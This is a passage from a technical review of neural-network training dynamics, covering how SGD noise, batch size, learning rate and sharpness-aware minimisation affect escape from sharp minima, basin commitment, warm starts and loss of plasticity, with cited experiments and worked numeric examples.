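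On the earlier surface with minima at y = 1 and y = −1, for example, a run no longer settles near either minimum if the added noise is proportional to y, with a strength above √2 per unit of y. It converges instead to the saddle between them, at the top of the barrier. Under the barrier theory, a run that reached this point would be most of the way to escaping.

Chen and colleagues looked for such traps in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. After training, several layers contained large clusters of neurons with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct neurons. This fits the theory, although the learning rate also affects training in ways unrelated to noise.

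"Collapse" here means a drop in the number of distinct neurons, and it can be useful. When Chen and colleagues continued training at a high learning rate after the loss and test accuracy had levelled off, the number of distinct neurons kept falling. The longer they waited before lowering the learning rate, the higher the final test accuracy. In a simplified linear model, they trace this benefit to the disappearance of weak patterns learned from the data, which are mostly noise.

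The theory relies on a continuous approximation of SGD, and when there are many weights it gives only a sufficient condition for attraction. It describes how a run can fail to leave a neighbourhood, which need not contain any minimum. A higher learning rate or a smaller batch helps a run leave a sharp minimum but strengthens the pull of this kind of trap. A lower learning rate can turn the attraction into repulsion and let the weights escape, unless they have landed exactly on the trap. The closer they are to it, the longer they take to get away.

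## Experiments that change the optimiser during training

Theory predicts when a run should leave a minimum, but the predictions rely on simplified loss surfaces. Researchers can test these predictions by saving a network's weights partway through training and continuing from that checkpoint in several branches. In each branch they change one thing, such as the batch size, the learning rate or the optimiser. The branches share a history up to the checkpoint, so differences between their endpoints come from the change, or from chance if they also use different random batches.

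A branch can end with lower sharpness and better test accuracy without leaving its basin. To check whether it has left, researchers can continue each branch with noise-free descent and compare the resulting networks, or measure the loss along a path between two endpoints.

### Switching the batch size

Keskar and colleagues trained a network with Adam at a batch size of 256 for 100 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) and saved the weights after each epoch. From each of these 100 checkpoints, they then trained for another 100 epochs with large batches. The runs that started from the first few checkpoints ended at sharp points and gained no test accuracy from the small-batch training. Runs that started after a certain number of small-batch epochs were more accurate and ended at flatter points.

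This supports their suggestion of enlarging the batch during training and shows that large batches don't lead to a sharp point from every starting point. It is weaker evidence that the early branches were trapped. On CIFAR-10, each small-batch epoch has about 195 updates, while a whole large-batch branch has only 1,000. A branch from a late checkpoint therefore starts with a nearly trained network and has little left to change.

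Switching the other way, from full-batch gradient descent to small batches, tests escape from a minimum more directly. In *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, Wu, Ma and E (2018) trained a fully connected network on 1,000 images of clothing from FashionMNIST and 200 extra examples with random labels. Full-batch gradient descent at η = 0.1 reached a minimum with a sharpness of 19.9, just below the stability threshold of 20.

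They used two limits to predict which branches would leave this minimum. The sharpness must not exceed 2/η, and the *non-uniformity* must not exceed about √B/η. Non-uniformity measures how much the curvature differs between examples. For a network with one weight, it is the standard deviation of the examples' curvatures. The non-uniformity at the starting minimum was 51.7.

| Branch | Limit that applies | Prediction | Result | Final test accuracy |
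|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, η = 0.1, B = 100 | Non-uniformity below 100 | Stays | Stayed | 70.90% |
| SGD, η = 0.1, B = 4 | Non-uniformity below 20 | Leaves | Left | 72.42% |
| Full batch, η = 0.3 | Sharpness below 6.7 | Leaves | Left | 72.69% |
| Full batch, η = 0.5 | Sharpness below 4 | Leaves | Left | 72.52% |

The escapes took only a few updates, much like the ten-update escapes that Wu, Wang and Su later measured. Sharpness fell abruptly and training accuracy dropped. The network then took far longer to fit the data again, and its sharpness hardly changed during that time.

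The benefit for test accuracy was small. The starting network scored 71.44%. The branches that left gained about one point, but the branch that stayed also changed, losing half a point. On the clean images alone, the starting network scored 80.04% and the branches that left scored between 80.26% and 80.73%.

Wu, Ma and E describe the new endpoints as different global minima. They illustrate this with a loss on a single weight x that averages two functions and has equally sharp minima at x = 0 and x = 1. The two functions have the same curvature at x = 0, but at x = 1 one is 19 times as curved as the other. Full-batch descent at η = 0.7 stays at either minimum. SGD uses one function at a time, so near x = 1 each update multiplies the distance from the minimum by either −1.66 or 0.86. The run moves away, crosses the barrier and settles at x = 0. SGD changes basins in this example, but Wu, Ma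 and E did not map the loss between the old and new endpoints of the networks, so those runs may only have moved to a flatter part of the same valley.

They also started from a minimum found by L-BFGS, which scales its steps using curvature estimates and can therefore settle at sharper points. Full-batch descent at η = 0.8 raised test accuracy from 69.5% to 70.82%, and SGD at η = 0.4 and B = 4 raised it to 73.25%. Gradient descent and SGD can thus easily leave a sharp minimum found by another method.

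### When a run commits to a basin

By contrast, a minimum that an SGD run has found itself is usually stable for that run. Yang and colleagues looked for the point at which such a run stops changing basins. From each checkpoint of their digit-recognition run, they used full-batch descent to reach the bottom of the basin the run occupied at the time. The reference run used B = 50 and η = 0.05.

To compare two of these endpoints, they divided the number of test images that both networks misclassified by the number that at least one misclassified. If each network makes 200 errors and they share 150, the similarity is 150/250 = 0.6. Reordering a network's neurons changes its weights but not its errors, so this measure, unlike a direct comparison of weights, does not treat reordered copies of the same network as different.

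The *freezing time* is the earliest checkpoint after which all the endpoints have a similarity above a fixed threshold. Yang and colleagues report that the choice of threshold made little difference. In 20 repeats of the reference run, branches that started later had flatter endpoints and lower test loss, but both measures changed more slowly for branches that started after about the average freezing time. Some of the flatness may come from weight rescaling in ReLU networks, but Yang and colleagues argue that this affects early and late branches alike.

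They then varied the learning rate η from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size B from 10 to 500, with 20 runs for each combination. All the runs started from the same weights. To compare learning rates fairly, they multiplied the number of updates before freezing by η. This adjusted freezing time increased with the noise scale η/B. With more noise, the endpoints of the 20 runs were also farther apart and flatter on average.

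Average test accuracy differed little between settings on this easy task. The best of the 20 runs was more accurate with more noise, but this is weak evidence that noise helps, because greater variation between networks tends to raise the best result even if the average is no higher.

In most settings, freezing happened no later than the point where the network first classified every training image correctly. The cross-entropy loss and its gradients do not vanish at that point, so the weights were still changing. This counts against the simpler explanation that the endpoints become similar because the run slows down. Gradient noise fades as a network approaches a perfect fit, so late checkpoints lie close together whether or not there is a barrier around them.

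Yang and colleagues explain the freezing with a model of two valleys of equal depth. As training proceeds, both valleys become flatter and the barrier between them grows. If the flatter valley is γ times as flat as the sharper one, the odds of finding the run in the flatter valley are roughly

√γ × exp((γ − 1)u)

where u is the exponent in the escape time from the sharper valley, which is inversely proportional to the noise. Take γ = 2. At u = 2 the odds are about 10 to 1, and doubling the noise at the same stage of training halves u and reduces them to about 4 to 1. More noise should therefore weaken the preference for the flatter valley.

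In the experiments, more noise led to flatter endpoints. In the model, this happens because a noisier run keeps moving between valleys until later, when the barrier is higher and the preference for the flatter valley is stronger. In the same example, doubling the noise multiplies the odds of ending in the flatter valley by about 1.4. Both valleys are stable throughout, so this preference does not depend on the instability that Wu, Ma and E describe.

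### Two noisy copies of one run

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested commitment without removing the noise. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies and trained both to the end with different batch orders and image augmentations. Then they measured the error of networks at 30 points on the straight line between the final weights:

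W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

The barrier is the highest error on the line between the two endpoints minus the average error of the endpoints. The network counted as stable to SGD noise from step k onwards if the barrier was below 2%.

| Network | Dataset | Stable from | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST digits | Start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
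| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

The table uses test error. Measured by training error, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point tested. For every network except LeNet, when copies separated at the very start, the error on the line between them reached the level of random guessing.

Copies that separate later also have less time to drift apart. To check whether this explained the result, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run after the split and restarted the learning-rate schedule. The barriers did not change. For the early splits, this mainly tested training time, because the standard schedule keeps the learning rate at its initial value for the first 32,000 steps anyway.

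The LeNet result appears to conflict with that of Yang and colleagues, who also started several runs on handwritten digits from the same weights but found barriers between the runs' endpoints. Frankle and colleagues measured classification error, whereas Yang and colleagues measured loss, which can rise along a line while most answers stay correct. The two studies also used different networks and optimisers.

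Two networks separated by a loss barrier on the straight line between them may still be connected by a curved path of low loss. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that low-loss straight lines usually require either a shared early stage of training or a reordering of one network's neurons to match the other's. Networks along a low-loss line can compute different functions, so *Flat oceans* (2026) measures loss and similarity of function separately when it compares pairs of small networks that branch from a shared checkpoint.

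In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a network, changed the weights of one slightly and trained both with exactly the same batches and augmentations. Early in training, a tiny change to a single weight was enough to produce a barrier between the final networks. Later, a change that small no longer did, but larger ones still could, even when the network was stable to ordinary training noise. A larger disturbance may therefore still move a run to a different low-loss region when SGD by itself no longer would.

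### Why runs don't follow the low-loss paths between minima

A curved low-loss path usually connects the points where independent training runs end, yet SGD does not move along these paths. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, attribute this to changes in curvature along the paths. They trained several residual networks on CIFAR-10 and constructed low-loss paths between pairs of them. Loss was often lower in the middle of a path than at its ends, but sharpness rose steeply between the ends.

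A valley whose floor is perfectly level shows why this matters:

L(x, y) = ½g(y)x²

The floor lies along x = 0, and g(y) is the steepness of the walls at position y. Noise keeps x away from zero. At any given distance from the floor, the loss is lower where the walls are gentler, so descent pushes the run in that direction. If the noise is the same everywhere, the average push along the floor is proportional to

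−T × g′(y)/g(y)

where T is the strength of the noise, roughly proportional to η/B. Without noise the run would sit on the floor and feel no push.

Di Carlo and colleagues started runs in the middle of a path and forced every SGD update to stay on it. The runs drifted back towards the ends, and did so faster with small batches and high learning rates. They kept drifting on the last stretch, even though this raised the loss. When the researchers removed the restriction, SGD left the path in other directions, so the experiment isolates one force and does not show how an ordinary run would move.

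Di Carlo and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that had shared the first part of their training. The longer the shared part, the smaller the loss barrier between the final networks, but the rise in curvature persisted after the loss barrier had disappeared. Here sharp regions confine a run by repelling it, rather than by trapping it in a sharp minimum. Gradient noise helps a run leave a sharp region but also makes it harder for the run to cross one.

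### Sharpness-aware training in the last few epochs

If a run commits to a basin early, it may seem that the sharpness of its final weights is also decided early. Experiments with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) show otherwise. SAM computes each gradient at a nearby point of higher loss. Its update is

w ← w − η ∇L(w + ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖)

The method moves a distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient to the original weights. Each update therefore requires two gradient computations instead of one.

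Zhou, Wang and colleagues (*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training*, 2024) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with SGD and switched to SAM at different points. They kept the initial weights, batch order and total number of epochs the same. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, one to five epochs of SAM at the end of training gave almost the same test error as using SAM throughout. The largest Hessian eigenvalue also dropped to about the same level as with full SAM training.

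Networks trained in the reverse order, with SAM for the first 80% of the epochs and SGD for the rest, were clearly less accurate than networks trained with SAM throughout, and they were also sharper. The final sharpness depended on the method used at the end of training.

SAM leaves minima where SGD would stay because its stability limit is stricter. For full-batch descent on a parabola with curvature a, take the simplified version that Zhou and colleagues analyse, in which the uphill step is ρ times the gradient, without the division by its length. Each update multiplies the distance from the minimum by

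1 − ηa(1 + ρa)

With η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.05, SAM is stable up to a curvature of 54, compared with 200 for plain gradient descent. At a curvature of 60, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 0.4 and converges, while each step of SAM multiplies it by −1.4 and moves away.

For random batches, Zhou and colleagues extend the condition that Wu, Wang and Su derived for SGD. With μ again for the overlap between the noise and the steep directions, a minimum can be stable for SAM only if

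‖H‖_F² × (1 + ρ²μ‖H‖_F²/B) ≤ B/(η²μ)

Without the term in ρ, this is the condition for SGD. SGD often ends at a minimum that only just satisfies its own condition, and so violates the stricter one that includes ρ. The expected loss then grows exponentially after the switch. Zhou and colleagues observed this rapid initial rise in the training loss of real networks.

The condition also suggests why a late switch is so effective. How much stricter SAM's limit is than SGD's depends on ρ/η. If this ratio is 0.5, the highest ‖H‖_F that SAM allows is about 9% lower than SGD's. If the learning rate then falls a hundredfold while ρ stays the same, SAM's limit is only a seventh of SGD's. This calculation applies to the simplified method, so it is only a rough guide to SAM in practice.

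Zhou and colleagues found no loss barrier on the straight line from the SGD solution to the solution reached after switching to SAM, and the curvature decreased steadily along it. They conclude that SAM escapes the original minimum and converges to a flatter one "within the same valley".

They argue that the run stays in the valley because the sides become less curved higher up. A run that is unstable at the bottom can climb to a less curved part, where it is stable again. They prove this only for a single weight and full-batch SAM, under limits on η and ρ, so the absence of a barrier in the trained networks is the more important evidence.

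### Raising the learning rate again

The full-batch branches at η = 0.3 and 0.5 in the clothing experiment show that a higher learning rate can dislodge a small network from its minimum. Developers of language models also raise the learning rate when they continue training a finished model on new data, because pretraining usually ends at a low rate that makes further learning slow. They call this *re-warming*, and they lower the rate again afterwards.

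In *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023) continued training Pythia, a model with 410 million weights. Pythia had already trained on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, and they trained it on 297 billion more from SlimPajama, a similar collection. They re-warmed the model by raising the learning rate to half, one or two times its original peak, then reduced the rate to a tenth of the new peak.

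The loss first rose on both collections. On the Pile it reached about 2.5, a level the model had passed earlier in pretraining, before falling again. Runs with a higher peak ended with a lower loss on SlimPajama but a higher loss on the Pile.

Without re-warming, the model did better on SlimPajama for the first 100 billion tokens but later fell behind. After 200 billion tokens, even a model trained from random weights did better. Low learning rates avoided the temporary damage but limited how much the model could eventually learn.

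To check whether the change of data caused the rise in loss, Gupta and colleagues re-warmed the same model on another 50 billion tokens from the Pile. The loss again rose and then fell. The losses on the two collections moved together, and plotting one loss against the other gave a straight line. They suggest that the model climbed out of a minimum and returned towards the same one as the learning rate decreased. This is possible, but they did not compare the weights before and after or measure the loss between them, and the losses could follow the same line even if the model moved to a different part of its valley.

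In this test the model did not fully regain its earlier loss, and Gupta and colleagues concluded that it could not recover. The run may have been too short. In their other runs, the learning rate fell over 240 billion tokens. If this run followed the same schedule, its learning rate was still about 92% of the peak when training stopped. A high learning rate raises the measured loss even if the model has forgotten nothing. The researchers would have had to lower the learning rate fully to separate this effect from lasting damage.

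Gradually increasing the learning rate at the start of training (warm-up) did not help much either. When Gupta and colleagues jumped straight to the peak rate, the loss spiked during the first few updates, but the spike had no later effect. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) also predicts little benefit from warm-up, using a formula fitted to training curves. A longer warm-up makes the rise in loss smoother, but warm-up takes up only a small part of training and barely changes the final loss.

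Larger experiments suggest that models can make up for the temporary loss. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues took trained models with 405 million and 10 billion weights, raised the learning rate and lowered it again, and mixed some of the old text into the new. On average, the models matched others trained from scratch on all the data, in final loss and on language benchmarks, with much less computation. For the move from the Pile to SlimPajama, 5% old text was enough, while for a move from English to German the researchers used 25%.

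Because re-warming itself causes some forgetting, Ibrahim and colleagues also propose schedules that hold the learning rate constant at a fairly high value across datasets and lower it only to produce a finished model. They cite DeepSeek-V2, whose developers continued training from a checkpoint saved before the learning rate had fallen. These results show that a healthy language model can recover from a deliberate disturbance, but the researchers did not measure the model's sharpness or test whether it had moved to a different basin.

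### From small image classifiers to pretrained models

In the image experiments, a run loses most of its ability to change basins early in training, but it can still move to much flatter weights in the last few epochs. Gradient updates may therefore still be able to reduce the sharpness when a run ends at a sharp point. Usually the settings at the end of training allow the run to stay there, and a smaller batch, a higher learning rate or a switch to SAM can make it leave within a few updates.

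The evidence for this comes mainly from small classifiers. The clothing network had only 1,200 training examples, and the main freezing experiments used handwritten digits, with one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 as a further check. What counts as "early" also depends on the task. The ImageNet networks became stable after 16% to 20% of training, and the CIFAR-10 networks after 1.5% to 3%. Freezing times from classifiers that reach zero training error may not apply to a model that sees each piece of text only once or a few times and never fits its data perfectly, because its gradients stay noisy throughout training.

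Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained models could often withstand changes to their weights orders of magnitude larger than randomly initialised networks could. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) likewise argues that branches of a language model should remain linearly connected, because such models are wide and have trained for a long time. The method relies on this connectivity when it averages the branches' weights.

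However, the stability that Kwok and colleagues measured varied greatly between tasks, and additional pretraining reduced it for some language models. They also cite work by Juneja and colleagues in which training noise alone sent fine-tuned copies of a language model to different basins. Fine-tuning can therefore sometimes move a large model to a different basin without any special intervention.

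All these branches started from working networks, which already had good solutions in or near their basins. Committing early to a basin does such a network little harm, because it can reach flatter weights or adapt to new data without leaving that basin. A collapsed network may be in a basin with no good solution, in which case moving to flatter weights there would not restore its performance.

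## Experiments that start from a damaged network

To test whether training can repair a bad network, researchers damage one on purpose or train it on a long series of changing tasks until it degrades. They then train it on a task that a new network can learn. If it ends up worse than a new network given the same training, its starting weights are the cause.

### Networks that first memorise random labels

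Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, damaged image classifiers by training them on corrupted data. They made several copies of each training image, set a random share of the pixels in each copy to zero and gave every copy a random label. Once a network had memorised these labels, they trained it on the original images with the true labels.

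They did this with four network designs on four datasets. Plain SGD fitted the true labels perfectly in nearly every case, and about as fast from the damaged start as from a random one. But test accuracy was up to 40 points lower from the damaged start. A ResNet18 (a residual network with 18 layers) reached 84.8% on CIFAR-10 from a random start and 56.0% from the damaged one.

Liu and colleagues then added three standard training techniques they had left out: data augmentation, momentum, and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The table gives the ResNet18's test accuracy with every combination of the three.

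| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Damaged start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% | 28.8 |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% | 4.0 |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% | 4.2 |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% | 0.2 |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% | 0.5 |
| Augmentation and momentum | 93.4% | 92.8% | 0.7 |
| Weight decay and momentum | 89.1% | 88.9% | 0.1 |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.0 |

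Weights that fit random labels misclassify about 90% of CIFAR-10 images, so their loss on the true labels is high and SGD starts to change them immediately. The damaged network therefore did not start trapped in a minimum of that loss. But plain SGD stops at the first perfect fit it reaches, and there was one near the starting weights. The run ended there, with a perfect fit to the training images but without regaining the lost test accuracy.

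Weight decay and augmentation change the loss so that this nearby fit is no longer good enough. Augmentation adds shifted and mirrored images that a network relying on memorised details will misclassify. Weight decay multiplies every weight by slightly less than 1 at each update. With the settings for CIFAR-10, 150 passes at the initial learning rate of 0.1 would shrink the old weights to about 5% of their size if weight decay acted alone.

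Momentum does not change the loss function, but it alone closed almost the whole gap. At the same learning rate and batch size, momentum of 0.9 makes each gradient move the weights ten times as far in total, which also raises the noise scale about tenfold. Noise is a more likely explanation than the noise-free stability threshold, because momentum raises that threshold from 2/η to 3.8/η. Liu and colleagues expected that a few updates at a very high learning rate could also force plain SGD away from a bad start, but they used standard schedules to keep this from affecting their comparison.

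They also measured how far the ResNet18's weights moved from the damaged start, as a multiple of the length of the final weight vector. The distance was about 0.2 with plain SGD and 12.4 with all three additions. A distance of 12.4 means the starting weight vector was at least 11 times as long as the final one, so much of that distance is shrinkage. In a network with batch normalisation, shrinkage alone changes the outputs very little.

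Liu and colleagues used two signs of an overcomplicated solution: the size of the weights and how easily small, deliberately chosen changes to an image fooled the network. A ResNet50 trained with plain SGD from a damaged start did worse on both. Its solution may well have been sharp too, but they did not measure sharpness, so the experiment gives no evidence that sharpness kept the network at that solution.

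### Warm starts

Even a warm start, in which training continues from the existing weights when new data arrive, can harm a network. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained a ResNet-18 to convergence on half of their CIFAR-10 training images and then on all of them. With SGD, it reached 51.7% accuracy on held-out images, against 56.2% for a network trained on all the images from random weights. With Adam, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%. The warm-started and randomly initialized networks fitted the training data equally well.

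All the images came from the same source, so the first half contained nothing misleading. Training on that half for a few passes was still enough to damage the network. Logistic regression, whose loss is convex, suffered no significant harm.

Ash and Adams then tried to repair the warm-started networks by varying the batch size from 16 to 128 and the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1 in both rounds of training. Some combinations closed the gap, but those runs took about as long as training from scratch, and their final weights had little correlation with the weights they started from. Further training can therefore undo this damage, but this discards what the first round learned.

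Weight decay did not close the gap, although it had helped Liu's networks. With the strongest penalty, random starts reached 72.7% and warm starts 63.9%. The learning rate may explain some of the difference between the studies, because the effect of weight decay on each update is proportional to the learning rate, which was 0.001 in this test, a hundredth of Liu's initial rate.

What did work was a simple change to the weights before each new round of training, which Ash and Adams call *shrink and perturb*:

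w ← λw + noise

where λ is between 0 and 1. In a ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to a neuron's input) or batch normalisation, multiplying all the weights by λ multiplies the final scores of an L-layer network by λ to the power L. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so the network gives the same answers with less confidence.

Suppose a three-layer network separates two classes and scores the right class 10 points above the wrong one before the scores become probabilities. Multiplying the weights by λ = 0.6 cuts this lead to 2.16 and lowers the probability of the right answer from 99.995% to 89.7%. The remaining error, which drives the updates, grows more than 2,000-fold. A warm-started network has almost no error left on the old images, so the new images produce much larger gradients and dominate training. Shrinking the weights restores the balance by increasing the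 error on the old images.

Ash and Adams tested the method by adding CIFAR-10 images 1,000 at a time and training to convergence after each addition. With λ = 0.6 and a little noise, the network matched the accuracy of one retrained from scratch each time and trained much faster. In a separate test with two rounds of training, noise without shrinking worked poorly. Strong noise gave 54.4% accuracy after 165 minutes of training, while random starts averaged 55.2% in 34 minutes. Shrinking only the last layer did not help either.

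Ash and Adams explain their result by the balance of gradients and do not measure curvature. If anything, their remedy should make the landscape sharper at first, because multiplying the weights by 0.6 in a layer followed by batch normalisation raises the curvature by a factor of 1/0.36, or about 2.8. The extra curvature may be useful, since a run in a sharper region is easier to dislodge at a given learning rate.

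### Losing the ability to learn

Networks that train on a long series of changing tasks often get worse at learning new ones. Researchers call this *loss of plasticity*. A network that has lost plasticity learns a new task less well than a freshly initialised network would. This differs from forgetting, in which a network can no longer do an old task.

Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, define plasticity at weights w as

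P(w) = b − average loss after a fixed amount of training from w on new targets

where b is the loss of a trivial solution. If b is 1, and a fresh network gets the loss down to 0.1 but a used one only to 0.4, plasticity has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6. For targets, they multiplied the output of a randomly initialised network by 100,000 and took the sine, which gives practically random numbers. Each test lasted 2,000 updates.

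The main setting was reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Many agents use a network to predict the future reward of each action. The training targets for these predictions depend partly on the network's own earlier predictions, so the targets keep changing even if the environment doesn't.

Adam can cause a network to lose plasticity when its task changes suddenly. The change makes gradients grow, and the running average that scales Adam's steps adapts more slowly than its momentum, so the steps become too large. If a gradient jumps from 0.01 to 1 and stays there, Adam's steps are about 6.5 times too large ten updates later with its usual averaging constants. In a network that had memorised random labels for digit images, changing the labels made the updates so large that most of the ReLU neurons became permanently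 inactive. Changing two of Adam's settings prevented this.

Networks also lost plasticity without such accidents. To find out why, Lyle and colleagues trained 128 agents on simple games built from image datasets. They compared plasticity with the size of the weights, the rank of the weight matrices, the number of inactive neurons and the variety of the network's internal features. Each measure correlated positively with plasticity in some games and negatively in others, so none is a general explanation.

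Lyle and colleagues then examined how the loss fell when agents at different stages of training learned new targets. The loss curves of the older networks had shallower slopes and were more erratic, whereas a network trapped in a bad minimum would make progress and then level off at a high loss. They conclude that the older networks had trouble reaching a minimum at all. This is some of the most direct evidence against the idea that a damaged network is stuck in a minimum, although it comes from small networks and a limited number of updates.

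Lyle and colleagues attribute the slow progress to a sharper landscape. They trained one network by gradient descent on changing targets and moved another in random directions by steps of the same length. The largest Hessian eigenvalues, measured on a new task, grew in both networks, but much faster under gradient descent. Among the remedies they tried, those thought to smooth the landscape worked best, especially *layer normalisation*, which rescales the signals in a layer separately for each input. It also improved scores across a benchmark of 57 Atari video games, though they caution that the improvement may not be due to plasticity.

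### Too sharp, or too flat in most directions?

Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) looked at the rest of the Hessian in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*. They argue that networks lose plasticity because the loss becomes flat in most directions, leaving few in which the network can learn. They measure this by the effective rank of the Hessian at the start of a new task, which is the number of its largest singular values needed to make up more than 99% of the sum of them all.

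The researchers first looked for exceptions to earlier explanations by repeatedly shuffling the labels of 1,280 digit images. Networks with ReLU neurons lost plasticity, and so did those with leaky ReLU neurons, which still respond weakly to negative inputs. With leaky ReLU, the updates grew larger as learning got worse, so shrinking updates could not be the cause. When they forced a network to keep its features varied, it still lost plasticity.

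They then ran four longer benchmarks, including one in which the network had to distinguish 500 pairs of ImageNet classes. Whenever plasticity fell, so did the effective rank. Penalties that kept the weights similar to their initial values preserved both. The most effective penalty sorted the initial and current weights before comparing them, so the network could rearrange its weights freely. For example, three weights could start at −1, 0 and 1 and end at 1, −1 and 0 without being penalized. Making the networks wider or deeper only delayed the loss of plasticity.

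This explanation overlaps with Lyle's more than it seems to. Suppose a Hessian has 100 eigenvalues of 1 and the rest are zero, so its effective rank is 100. If one of those 100 rises to 10,000 and the others stay at 1, the effective rank drops to 1, although no direction has become flatter. A fall in effective rank can therefore mean that curvature has disappeared, or that the sharpest direction has become much sharper than the others. Lewandowski and colleagues also estimated the rank from the gradients of individual examples, an approximation that became less accurate as plasticity declined.

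*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025) examined the full range of eigenvalues instead of a single number. On the ImageNet benchmark, an ordinary network had many clearly positive eigenvalues at the start of task 50. By task 300, nearly all of them had collapsed towards zero and only a few large ones remained. This supports the view that directions go flat.

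They also analyse a simplified ReLU network to show why flat directions slow learning. The error splits into independent parts, one for each direction, and each update multiplies the part in a direction of curvature a by 1 − ηa, where η is the learning rate. After 1,000 updates with η = 0.01, 0.004% of the error remains in a direction of curvature 1, while 99% remains in a direction of curvature 0.001. The network fails on a new task if too much of its initial error lies in flat directions.

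High sharpness can also slow learning. If the largest eigenvalue rises to 10,000, full-batch gradient descent is stable only at learning rates below 0.0002. At that limit, 82% of the error along a direction of curvature 1 remains after 1,000 updates. In both cases, learning is slow because the curvatures are very unequal, not because the network is stuck in a minimum. Such slow learning would produce the shallow learning curves that Lyle and colleagues found.

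Prakash and colleagues propose a remedy that combines weight decay with a penalty for losing variety in the network's features. It matched or beat existing methods on several series of image tasks and in reinforcement learning. They also report that other successful remedies, though designed for different supposed causes, all prevent the eigenvalues from collapsing. The collapse is therefore a good indicator of lost plasticity, but it could still be a side effect of something else that the remedies fix.

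### Resets against SAM

If sharpness were the main cause of lost plasticity, the method that lowered it most should restore the most performance. *PLASTIC* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2023) compared SAM with resets in agents that learned Atari games and simulated control tasks from images. At regular intervals (every 40,000 updates for Atari), the resets gave the last few layers new random weights and left the earlier layers unchanged. After each reset, the agent relearned from a *replay buffer*, a store of its past experience.

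The table shows average scores after removing the best and worst quarters of runs, with uncertainty intervals in brackets. On Atari, 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to a human player.

| Method | Atari, 26 games | Control, 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.258 (0.224–0.292) | 213 (146–304) |
| Layer normalisation | 0.259 (0.235–0.293) | 412 (332–488) |
| SAM | 0.325 (0.296–0.354) | 278 (196–371) |
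| Resets | 0.343 (0.314–0.373) | 514 (434–590) |
| SAM and resets | 0.411 (0.377–0.447) | not tested |

Lee and colleagues also measured the largest Hessian eigenvalue in the Atari agents. In their survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) point out that resets gave better scores than SAM even though the agents with resets had much higher curvature. They conclude that sharpness cannot be the only mechanism.

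The conclusion is sound, but the Atari result is closer than this suggests. The intervals for SAM and resets overlap, and SAM had the higher median over games, 0.327 to 0.291. The gap was much larger on the control tasks, but the researchers measured curvature only on Atari, and they took the control scores for resets from an earlier study rather than running those agents themselves. Layer normalisation provides evidence at least as strong, because it also flattened the landscape on Atari but barely changed the score.

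Sharpness still seems to matter, because SAM and resets together did clearly better than resets alone. Lee and colleagues explain this with an experiment on CIFAR-10. When new images arrived in 100 instalments, SAM and layer normalisation helped most. When the images stayed the same but the labels changed meaning 100 times, resets helped most, as did a type of neuron that keeps passing gradients on. A flat landscape may therefore help a network adapt to new inputs, but not to changes in what the labels mean.

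Koster and Kukla (2024), in *Neural Network Plasticity and Loss Sharpness*, tested SAM on series of digit-recognition tasks and found no benefit. Across 100 tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently, accuracy changed by an average of −0.0042 per task with SAM and −0.0003 with SGD, both at a learning rate of 0.01. The test is weak because the networks trained with SGD lost so little plasticity that SAM had almost nothing to prevent, and because the study does not report whether SAM made these networks flatter.

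Even if resets clearly outperformed the alternatives, that would not prove that they work by restoring the network's ability to learn. Klein and colleagues note that a reset also changes how an agent behaves, which can lead it to try new actions and collect more useful experience. Supervised experiments such as those on CIFAR-10 avoid this problem, because the data do not depend on the network.

### Resetting less of the network

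A full reset of a layer destroys what the layer had learned, and agents recover by relearning it from the replay buffer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023) warns that this recovery depends on the size of the buffer. In a short Atari benchmark the buffer holds everything the agent has seen, but in the standard long one it holds only 4 million of 200 million frames, which may be too few for a quick recovery. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that the benefit of resets depended strongly on their frequency.

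Partial resets are meant to preserve more of what the network has learned. Some agents apply shrink and perturb to the early layers, for example keeping 80% of each old weight and adding 20% of a newly initialized one, and fully reset only the last layers. Klein and colleagues report that well-tuned shrink and perturb also suits agents without a replay buffer, for which full resets are risky.

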